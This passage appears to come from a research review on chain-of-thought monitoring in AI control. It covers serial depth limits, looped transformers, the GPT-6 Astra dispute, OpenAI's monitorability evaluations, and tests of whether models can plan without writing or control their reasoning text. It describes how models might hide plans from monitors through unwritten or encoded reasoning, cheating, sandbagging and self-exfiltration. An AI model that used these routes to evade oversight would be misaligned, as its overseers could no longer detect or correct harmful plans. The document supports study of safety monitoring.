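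With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided its internal vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. Roughly, the model writes the output of one gate per token. Each gate depends on only a couple of earlier outputs, so a few layers are enough to look them up and combine them. In experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on problems that are hard to do in parallel, such as working out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements. The improvement was especially large for transformers with few layers.

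Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length (about ten steps for an input of 1,000 tokens). On standard assumptions, it still cannot tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. A number of steps proportional to the input length adds real power on sequential problems. The hardest of these problems therefore require more than a brief note, which gives a monitor more text to examine.

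All these results concern a fixed network given ever longer inputs. Planning a particular theft is a problem of fixed size, so the results can't establish whether a particular network could do it without writing out its reasoning. That depends on how deep real networks are and how much of their depth they can use.

### How deep current networks are

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed the measure of depth that Redwood Research wants companies to report. The method breaks a network's calculation into elementary operations, most of them on two numbers, and counts the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes a chain of 10 additions, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. The count is an upper limit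 because there may be a shorter way to compute the same thing.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit ranges from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the largest model's limit.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

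depth ≈ L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network keeps for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. For 100 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of about 131,000 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600 operations. Each of the 100 "steps" in the earlier example is therefore a chain of about 86 elementary operations. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly, and developers have mostly added sequential computation by having models write more.

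Any such count depends on the definition of "readable." Sheffield and colleagues treat a token as readable if the model first learned to use it from human material, developers have not since added new symbols without meanings learned this way, and nobody has altered the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. This rule lets a company calculate a model's depth before training it. But a chain of thought that degenerates into gibberish during training still qualifies as readable, so a low depth does not guarantee that a monitor can understand the text.

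### What models can do without writing

A model's depth limits how many steps it can reason through without writing them down, and models may use very little of that depth. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on a simple puzzle. Four letters start in four boxes, the model reads a list of 2 to 24 swaps, and it must say where the letters end up. A random guess is right about 4% of the time.

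The best models were almost perfect even with 24 swaps when they wrote out the state after each one. Every model scored about the same as guessing when it had to answer directly on problems with four or more swaps. Direct answers improved only on two-swap problems, where accuracy among the ordinary released versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 rose from 9% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 58% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

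One of the models, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, has a depth limit of 8,754 operations. Following four swaps should take far fewer, yet the model could not do it without writing out its reasoning.

Xin also tested whether the models relied on what they wrote. Xin changed the arrangement of the boxes partway through a model's written solution, then let the model continue. A model that relies on its text should reach the wrong answer that follows from the false arrangement. The smallest Qwen3 models did this 16–18% of the time, and the largest did it 97–100% of the time. Reliance also rose with size in Gemma 3 and in Meta's Llama 3.

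Some of this rise is unsurprising, because a model that cannot follow swaps cannot follow them from a false state either. Across all 25 models, reliance and skill at the puzzle had a correlation of 0.99. But when Xin counted only problems on which the model had made no mistakes before the edit, reliance still rose with size, from about 40% in the smallest Qwen3 models to nearly 100% in the largest.

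The finding seems to contradict a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, who found that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning. According to Xin, their tasks were often easy enough for a large model to do internally, so it could reach the right answer whatever the text contained. On this view, reliance depends on how hard the task is for the particular model, so as models improve, they rely less on text for some tasks and start using it properly for harder ones.

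This supports monitoring on hard tasks, but the evidence is narrow. Xin used a single puzzle and models far smaller than the leading ones, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. The largest models were already close to 100%, so the results cannot show when reliance would start to fall. A model that followed a false state could also still have been doing other reasoning internally.

### Having to write and tending to write

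According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a model might reason in text out of necessity, because it cannot do the task any other way, or out of propensity, because it tends to write even when it doesn't need to. The largest Qwen3 model needs to write to solve Xin's four-swap problems, but it can solve more than half of the two-swap problems without writing.

When a model writes out its reasoning, a monitor can't tell whether it had to or did so out of habit. The difference matters when the text contains no plan, because that is strong evidence that no plan exists only if the model could not have made one without writing it down. Schulz's two-part safety argument therefore requires that the model need to write out its reasoning, not just that it usually does.

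A model's habit of reasoning in text is still useful for monitoring. Models have often stated in their reasoning that they were about to cheat or sabotage a task, which allowed monitors to catch them. According to the position paper, nobody knows how often the models needed to write this reasoning down and how often they did so from habit. The difference matters because a habit can change much more easily than a limit on computation. For example, it could change if a developer rewarded shorter reasoning to save money, or if a model learned that someone reads what it writes.

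Even if hard tasks require written reasoning, some serious harms may need little reasoning. According to the position paper, many of the worst harms, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems unnoticed, are likely to require long reasoning. But an agent that already has full access to a hospital's records could destroy them with one command. Giving agents more access increases the harm they can do without a long plan.

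### What has to appear in the text

The serial argument does not require the text to be legible. The proof by Li and colleagues only requires tokens that the model can write and later look up, so it would still hold if every word had a different meaning from its usual one. A model solving the box puzzle could swap the letters A and C throughout its reasoning and still get the right answer.

A separate reason to expect legible text is that models first learn to write by imitating people, so they start out using words roughly as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this expectation weakens as training gives the text other purposes. Training a model to reason rewards whatever text leads to correct answers, whether or not a person could follow it. They believe this training has so far shaped the text less than imitation has, but that this could change if developers do much more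 of it. They also accept that a transformer can in principle hide computation in ordinary-looking text, and expect that a developer who trained a model to do so would eventually succeed.

The argument also doesn't imply that the model will write down the incriminating part of its reasoning. If a task takes 5,000 sequential steps, a 100-layer model has to write at least 50 tokens. But if the decision to steal something takes only 60 of those steps, the model can make it while computing a single token. The model doesn't have to store the decision, because it can reach it again at every token. The decision could then influence the whole text without appearing anywhere in it.

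The billing agent from the earlier example could write down a server address, some file sizes and the times of the nightly backup. It would need these facts to copy the customer records, but it might also need them for an honest repair. The same thing happened without bad intent in the medical diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied.

The argument does apply to harmful reasoning that is long. If working out how to avoid detection takes more sequential steps than the network can do for one token, the model must write intermediate results into the text, either openly or in encoded form. A monitor can therefore miss harmful reasoning that is short or encoded, but long reasoning that isn't encoded must leave readable traces.

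### Recurrent depth

All of this depends on a limit on sequential steps per token, which developers can change. In a network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the text passes through the same layers several times before the model chooses a token. A stack of 100 layers used four times gives 400 sequential steps per token instead of 100. A problem of 4,000 steps then needs at least 10 written tokens instead of 40, so a monitor may have less to read. This design appeals to developers because it makes the network deeper without adding parameters to store.

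Other changes would raise the limit much further. The table applies the analyses by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sheffield and colleagues to the 100-layer example, with 1,000 tokens of text or the equivalent number of internal steps.

| Design | Longest chain of steps without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 |
| Looped transformer, four passes | 400 |
| Network that also carries a running internal state from token to token | about 1,100 |
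| Latent chain of thought, with internal states fed back in place of words | 100,000 |
| Network with an unreadable memory that lasts from task to task | no fixed limit |

Looping is a small change by comparison, and extra layers could provide anything it adds. Two passes through 60 layers give about the same depth as one pass through 120. The worry is that a developer could easily add more loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post, describes a research model called Huginn, whose developers trained it with up to 32 loops and then ran it with 64.

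Counting loops can also understate the depth. To save memory, some looped designs let the early passes for a new token use results from the late passes for previous tokens. Information can then return to earlier layers without going through the text, and the depth grows with the length of the text even with only a few passes per token.

A limit on the depth of released models might also miss skills learned from deeper models. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs could pick up skills it could not have learned by itself, possibly including steganography. They would like companies to disclose when they train models this way.

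### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher then at Redwood Research, wrote that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He mainly feared that OpenAI would keep increasing the amount of unwritten reasoning until Astra's successors hardly needed text. Kahn (2026) found in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that several other experts also worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which they expected other companies to follow and extend.

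Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 dates from 2023, before models routinely wrote long chains of thought. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) took the reply to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, and noted that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Greenblatt and Pachocki had both co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which listed as one threat to monitoring architectures that allow more latent reasoning.

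If the figure is right, it rules out the worst fears. Even at twice the depth, a model that once needed 1,000 tokens for a long calculation would still need about 500. But GPT-4 is hard to use as a baseline because its depth is not public. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. They estimate that even a doubling equals years of growth in the depth of ordinary transformers. Pachocki also did not say whether the figure covers the work on one token or a whole run, which would matter if Astra's passes share memory as described above.

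In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doubts that looping explains why Astra writes less of its reasoning. Reusing layers adds computation before each token but does not suppress the chain of thought. Ordinary extra layers also add computation, so a larger model might need less text too. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Astra's architecture is responsible.

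Raschka is right that looping hides reasoning no more than other ways of adding depth do. But this leaves open how much deeper Astra is than its predecessors, and that matters regardless of how OpenAI added the depth.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it. The technology news site The Stack reports that OpenAI is confident the architecture did not cause this, and that the change goes along with Astra's greater ability to do tasks without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think the cause is unclear and that the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth being a significant cause.

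OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying of the two. If greater depth were the cause, developers could restore monitorability by limiting depth. But if depth has hardly changed, Astra has become better at using it. Much smaller models fail at four swaps, which suggests that networks can leave much of their depth unused. A limit on depth would force the longest reasoning into text, but models could still learn to do more of the shorter reasoning without text.

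## Experiments on what readable reasoning adds to a monitor

If long reasoning has to pass through text, a monitor that reads the text should do better than one that sees only the model's actions. OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* measured how much better. It used 13 evaluations made up of 24 test environments, according to OpenAI's own account, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

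### Three ways to check a monitor

To check whether a monitor's reports are correct, researchers need information about the model's behaviour that doesn't come from its reasoning. OpenAI used three experimental designs to get this information.

An intervention evaluation tests whether a monitor can tell why a model behaved as it did. The model answers the same question with and without a controlled change, such as a hint that points to one answer. If the hint changes the model's answers, the monitor should find signs of the hint in the reasoning.

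Process evaluations use problems with only a few known solutions. If a mathematics problem can be solved only with certain theorems, a model that solves it has almost certainly used one of them. Human experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. If the model found a solution the experts had not listed, a good monitor would appear to perform badly.

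In an outcome-property evaluation, a monitor uses a model's reasoning or actions to predict something about the output that researchers can check. In a coding task, for example, researchers may be able to establish whether the model cheated on the tests. This design is the closest to what AI control needs, because it measures whether a monitor can spot a harmful act.

Some tasks test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bias, and other misbehaviour such as lying and cheating. Others are neutral and involve no misbehaviour. OpenAI expects the neutral tasks to become more useful as models improve, since a model that rarely misbehaves leaves little misbehaviour for a monitor to detect. It is still unclear how well results on neutral tasks predict failures in real use.

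### The score

The study uses the score described earlier, g-mean². It multiplies how often the monitor flags cases that have the property (the true positive rate) by how often it passes cases that don't (the true negative rate). A monitor with rates of 0.90 and 0.95 scores 0.855. One that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

Accuracy would be a poor substitute for these two rates. If a model cheats in 10 runs out of 1,000, a monitor that flags nothing is right 99% of the time. They also don't depend directly on how often the model cheats, so researchers can use them to compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does.

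In real use, though, the rarity of harm matters a lot. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor with rates of 0.90 and 0.95 reads 100,000 runs. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful runs and raises 4,995 false alarms. Swapping the two rates leaves the score at 0.855, but the monitor now catches 95 harmful runs and raises 9,990 false alarms. A developer choosing a monitor therefore needs both rates. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tested 22 models as monitors, found a consistent trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

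Intervention evaluations need a different true positive rate. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The hint must have caused at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, or 75% of the hinted answers, but nobody can say which ones. The monitor therefore gets full marks if it flags at least 75% of them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of rule, which amounts to

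credit = min(share flagged / minimum share caused by the hint, 1)

A monitor that flagged 60% of the hinted answers would score 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The rule is lenient, because 75% is only a minimum and the monitor doesn't have to flag the right 75%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the definition of an effect also leaves out cases where the hint influences the reasoning without changing the outcome. For example, it would not count a case where a model used a hint to confirm an answer it would have given anyway.

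### Reading thoughts and watching actions

OpenAI tested monitors on the same behaviour, giving some only the chain of thought, some only the actions and final answer, and some everything. In almost every setting, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and answers.

The action-only result gives a rough idea of how well monitoring would work if the reasoning became unreadable, though developers who lost the chain of thought would presumably put more work into monitoring actions.

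OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. The comparison included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, and outsiders could read the full reasoning of all three. These models are now old, and at least one newer model is less monitorable.

Monitorability was very low, far below the average, on Scruples, a test of whether monitors can see sycophancy in a model's reasoning. A weak spot like this may matter more for control than the average does, because a harmful plan could go undetected if the monitor misses just one kind of reasoning.

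OpenAI also let monitors think for longer about the behaviour of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, and their scores rose faster when they could see the chain of thought. More capable monitors generally did better. In AI control, the trusted monitor is often the weaker model, so it is good news that a developer may be able to make up some of the difference with computing time.

The researchers also asked the model afterwards whether, for example, it had used the hint or done something "sketchy". Giving the monitor the model's reasoning about these questions generally improved the scores, especially when the original reasoning was short. Giving it only the model's reply helped less. The models apparently disclosed less in their replies to the user than in their reasoning.

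OpenAI calls this work preliminary. The method adds little overhead, because a developer can ask the follow-up questions only in suspicious cases. But it depends on the model reasoning in the follow-up as if no one will read it, and a model that hid its reasoning the first time would have the same incentive to hide it again.

### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A longer text has more room for a motive or plan to appear, and a developer can often lengthen the reasoning by changing a setting.

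More reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the developer rewards the successful ones, might make reasoning harder to read. OpenAI lists several ways this could happen: limits on length encourage models to write less, models may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards, and the language may drift at random.

OpenAI looked for such damage in two of its large training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. That makes steady decay under ordinary training less likely, but two runs from one company can't establish what would happen in much larger runs.

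Larger networks can do more reasoning between tokens, which might make them harder to monitor. To test this, OpenAI built a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort.

A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match the ability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The small model needs more computation per answer and may be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI did not account for the extra time users would have to wait.

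This is one of the few results here that a developer can act on directly, but it is less certain than the comparison of monitors because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests also covered the same subjects as the training, so the tax could be higher on unfamiliar work. Using a smaller model also doesn't help when only the largest one can do the job.

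### A correction to the method

In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for the score. The accompanying post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also corrected a flaw in the intervention evaluations.

The flaw came from random variation. Each question has 30 runs with the intervention and 30 without. Even if a hint does nothing, the model will, by chance, pick the hinted answer slightly more often with the hint than without it on about half of all questions. The original method kept every question with a positive measured effect. When the hint had actually done nothing, the method still penalized the monitor for not detecting its influence.

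Keeping only large effects does not solve the problem if the same runs serve to choose the questions and to score them. Questions that pass by luck will look as though they have strong effects, so their scores will be wrong too. The new method splits the runs:

1. It uses 18 of the 30 runs on each side to decide whether the effect is real. The effect must be more than 1.96 times its standard error, a common statistical threshold.
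2. If the question passes, the other 12 runs on each side determine the score.

Suppose the model picks the hinted answer in 3 of 18 runs without the hint. If it picks that answer in 7 of 18 runs with the hint, the effect is 22 percentage points, below the threshold of about 28, so the question is excluded. If it does so in 11 of 18, the effect is 44 points and the question is kept.

The correction changed the original finding that monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) during one of the large training runs. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, and most of what remained was noise. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions now pass the filter, and OpenAI no longer reports a score. The apparent decline was therefore not evidence of hidden sandbagging, but the test can no longer measure how visible sandbagging would be at that stage.

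The filter also makes models harder to compare. A hint may change one model's answer but not another's, so two models given the same test can be scored on different questions.

Other developers have begun to use the release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the two-stage method to a new model, Beam, and compares it with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size that shows its full reasoning. The two models did equally well on the process tasks.

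### When reasoning can help a monitor

The experiments leave open why reading the reasoning helps. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out the conditions under which it can. (Anwar was also the lead author of the work on the steganographic gap.)

They start with an ideal monitor that knows exactly how the model behaves. It tries to predict some property of the model's output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The uplift is how much its accuracy improves when it reads the chain of thought as well as the prompt. They prove that

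0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × information)

Here "information" means how much the reasoning reveals about the property beyond what the prompt reveals. If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the uplift can be at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If it adds none, even an ideal monitor gains nothing from reading it.

This is a stricter condition than it may seem. The reasoning can tell a reader a lot about the output without revealing the property that matters:

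information about the output = information about the property + information about everything else in the output

A model may need its notes to write a program even if they don't help a monitor tell whether the program cheats. For example, the notes might reveal only which sorting method the program will use. Bürger and colleagues found the same general pattern in medical diagnoses.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. One is the information gap, which is how badly the monitor misjudges what the model will do after writing a given text. The other is elicitation error, which is how badly it judges the property even when it knows the output. The shortfall in accuracy is at most

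√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

A hidden code widens the information gap, while a plausible excuse that distracts the monitor causes elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to matter more for now because current models have limited ability to hide reasoning in ordinary text. Giving the monitor more computing time or a better prompt may reduce elicitation error but would not necessarily help with a code.

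Using the model to monitor itself removes the information gap, because the model predicts its own behaviour perfectly. But the proof covers only what the monitor can work out, not whether it would report what it finds.

Anwar and colleagues assume that the prompt and output together determine the property, apart from some randomness. An ideal monitor that could see both would therefore gain nothing from the reasoning, yet OpenAI's monitors gained a great deal from it.

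Readable reasoning probably helps for two reasons. In the intervention evaluations, the output can't show whether a hint caused the answer, because the answer looks the same either way. In other cases the actions contain the evidence, but a real monitor can detect cheating more easily by reading "I will cheat on this test" than by analysing hundreds of lines of code. The second advantage could shrink as monitors get better at analysing actions, but the first would remain.

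Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want companies to regularly report uplift, measured against a monitor that sees only actions. They note that uplift could shrink either because the reasoning has become less useful or because action-only monitoring has improved. Outsiders could tell which only if the company published each monitor's score separately.

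OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published such comparisons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind report scores for monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both, while Anthropic reports how monitors do on a sabotage test with and without the reasoning. The tasks, conditions and measures differ, so the figures can't show whose models' reasoning helps a monitor most.

### Steps that do no work

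Longer reasoning gives monitors more to read, but some of it may not affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens in nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems.

At each step of the written reasoning, the researchers used the network's internal state to estimate how likely the model already was to give the correct answer. They counted the model as having settled on that answer if the probability was above 0.3, then checked whether the text had stated it yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

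The most common mismatch was reasoning that continued after the model had settled on an answer. This made up 58.0% of about 168,000 mismatches, although the categories overlap. The text looked like ordinary deliberation, and AI judges that saw only the text usually misclassified it.

The researchers also changed the text to see whether these steps mattered. Replacing the steps that fell only into this category lowered accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Much of this text was therefore probably not even a useful check on the answer.

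Agreement rates varied greatly by task. The rate was 91% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems, but 4% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a planning task. Written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where agreement was lowest, though the planning task accounts for much of that pattern.

Reasoning steps that don't affect a model's decision can still be useful to a monitor. A model that has already decided to cheat may explain its plan afterwards, and that explanation is as useful to the monitor as one written earlier. The risk is that a reader takes a long, careful text as evidence that the model decided carefully. The model may have decided before writing most of the text, for reasons it never wrote down.

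The study's measure of internal commitment is also fairly crude. It tracks the probability of a known correct answer, so it could miss a belief that the network represents in some other way. It provides little evidence about open-ended agent work, where there may be no single answer to settle on. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have.

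### Why faithfulness is a separate question

Idle steps make a chain of thought less faithful, meaning it reflects the model's actual computation less well, but they don't necessarily make it less monitorable. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text leaves out part of the computation, but any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning.

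*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two case studies to argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, and vice versa.

The first experiment used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in the network's internal activity that correlated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. This suggests that the activity behind that part of the written reasoning had some influence on the answer.

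A jury of three OpenAI models then classified the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It got 42% of the cases exactly right, while calling every analysis correct would have got 53%. In one case, the DeepSeek model wrote that hidden null characters would make a program overflow its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this explanation, though the overflow could not happen because the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

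An independent human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, but the jury did not. So the material contained the relevant information, and the monitor's failure to use it is a clear example of elicitation error.

The second case study tested the effect of authority by adding a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. The claim often changed the same DeepSeek model's response. On a balanced set of 22 cases, a monitor correctly identified every changed answer. But seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the effect inside the network failed, so the monitor's success did not show that the written reasoning was faithful.

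It did not show that the reasoning was useful either. In these cases, the changed answers were wrong and the others were right, so a simple rule that used only the final answer also scored 22 out of 22. Without an action-only comparison, a test of chain-of-thought monitoring can easily overstate how much the reasoning helps. OpenAI's design includes this comparison.

The general argument is sound, but the security case is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. The effect of removing the internal direction was of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the reasoning was faithful. The jury also had the unusual task of deciding whether a technical analysis was right, which can be much harder than noticing that a model has written down a plan to cheat.

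Li, Ma and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list each link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and say whether they tested or assumed it. For AI control, the most important link is the one from the model's written reasoning to the verdict. A company that reports only better faithfulness scores has not shown that its monitor catches more harm.

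### Models with nothing to hide

Most of these experiments tested models that had no particular reason to hide anything. A model usually loses nothing by mentioning a hint it followed, and a model solving a physics problem has no reason to hide which theorem it used. The results therefore measure how much reasoning helps a monitor when the model writes it more or less openly.

That is different from measuring how readable the reasoning would stay if the model had a reason to encode it. Two models that write equally clear reasoning during the tests would get the same score, even if one cannot write any other way and the other could switch to a code to keep something from its monitor. If the second model used its code during the tests, its score would probably fall, but only on tasks where the code hid the property the monitor had to find.

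*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models' monitorability scores on six of the OpenAI evaluations with how well the models followed instructions about their own reasoning. The relationship varied with the instruction and the evaluation, so even a better average monitorability score would not be a reliable guide to how much control a model has over what it writes.

Researchers who wait for models to misbehave on their own may also see too few examples. OpenAI warns that models may recognise an evaluation and act differently in it, and that better-aligned models produce fewer examples for monitors to find. Researchers can get around the shortage by telling a model to hide its reasoning and testing whether it can.

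---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use the PDF of *Monitoring Monitorability* (S9). The researcher reports that the tool marked the paper "not to be used" and said not to seek it elsewhere, and asks you to check whether that covers this copy. I relied on OpenAI's summary and the April 2026 release instead, so the section lacks the paper's numerical scores and much of its detail on individual environments. Earlier sections also draw on the paper.

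## Tests of whether frontier models can omit or shape their written reasoning

A model can keep part of its reasoning from a monitor by doing that part inside the network without writing it down, or by shaping what it writes so that the text gives the monitor no useful information. For the first method, testers measure no-CoT capability, which is how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning. For the second, they measure CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its written reasoning contains or looks like.

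To keep a plan out of its written reasoning without using a code, a model usually needs to be able to plan without writing and to control what it writes. A model that can plan a theft without writing but has poor control over its text may still write the plan down out of habit. A model with excellent control that can't plan without writing must either encode the plan or give up planning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces models' abilities to omit and shape their written reasoning to how developers design and train them, but calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. High scores show that a model could hide some of its reasoning, but not that it does.

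### Minutes of unwritten reasoning

Testers measure no-CoT capability by switching off a model's written reasoning and making it answer immediately. The answer has to be short, such as a single number, because otherwise the model could reason in the answer itself or in the commands it sends to its tools.

Testers then convert the result into a 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. If a model solves most problems that take people two minutes, half of those that take ten, and few that take an hour, its horizon is ten minutes.

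Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applied this method to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The test is cheap to run, and Redwood suggested that companies track the time horizon as a lower limit on how much reasoning a model could do without a monitor seeing it.

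GPT-6 Astra broke with that trend. On competition mathematics, AISI measured its horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's December report puts Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes and that of every model tested before it at about six minutes or less. These horizons are estimates of how long a strong competition student would need to solve the problems.

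*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a LessWrong post, reached a similar answer with a wider range of tasks. The researchers are fairly sure that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and think it is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They had earlier used data up to April 2026 to forecast horizons of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. At one doubling a year, growth from three minutes to 30 takes a little over three years, but Astra came out five months after their data ended.

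None of these figures is precise. AISI warns that its estimate may be too high because Astra's training data may have included some of the problems and their answers. Astra scored close to the maximum on the LessWrong team's tasks, so few tasks were hard enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%.

Astra did much better than earlier models on puzzles that need many steps in a row, such as a chain of look-ups in which each result gives the place to look next. Contamination is less likely to explain all of the increase on these puzzles, because a model would have trouble memorising the answers. Such puzzles should also lead models to write out their reasoning. Astra can do more of the steps unaided than earlier models could, whether because of recurrent depth or for some other reason.

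The time a person takes to solve a problem is still a poor measure of how many steps a network needs. A student may spend most of half an hour on routine algebra and dead ends, and a network that recognises the type of problem can skip both. It also doesn't follow that Astra can do half an hour's worth of planning for a theft without writing out its reasoning. A competition problem supplies everything the solver needs in a few lines, while planning a theft depends on facts about a particular company and its defences.

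### Following instructions about the text

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of the second ability. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain relevant words, use only lower-case letters, or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that comply.

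OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and their scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models understood the instructions. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking one, but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, and all models did worse when they reasoned for longer. Telling the models they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring for now. But it said it did not know why the scores were so low, or whether they would stay low as models improved. So it proposed using the test as an early warning and promised to report the results for each new frontier model.

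The warning came within six months. In September, OpenAI compared Astra with two earlier models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Share of chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared in all three sets of exam questions that OpenAI used and in all eight types of instruction. AISI found a similar change in its own test, in which Astra followed the instruction 93% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%.

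OpenAI compared chains of similar length because a longer chain gives a model more chances to break the instruction. Suppose that a 1,000-token chain has 50 sentences, that the instruction applies to each of them, and that slips are independent. A model that slips in 1% of sentences would then comply throughout the chain with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%, which is Astra's score. GPT-5.6 Sol's score would correspond to slips in 3.6% of sentences, and GPT-5.5 Thinking's to slips in 7.8%. At the same slip rate, Astra would comply throughout fewer than 1% of 10,000-token chains.

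Real slips probably cluster, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they fit what AISI found in December, when it told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. This limit helps control because a model with a long project would have to keep its plan out of its written reasoning throughout, and a monitor might need only one slip to detect the plan.

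Asking a model to leave something out is also a better test than most of those in CoT-Control, because many of the instructions there have little to do with hiding reasoning. In an example from OpenAI, models were given a physics question and told to alternate capital and small letters in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its reasoning on whether to obey, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to avoid the difficulty by writing mostly symbols. Astra complied at once, and its reasoning looks odd but contains the full calculation, which anyone can follow.

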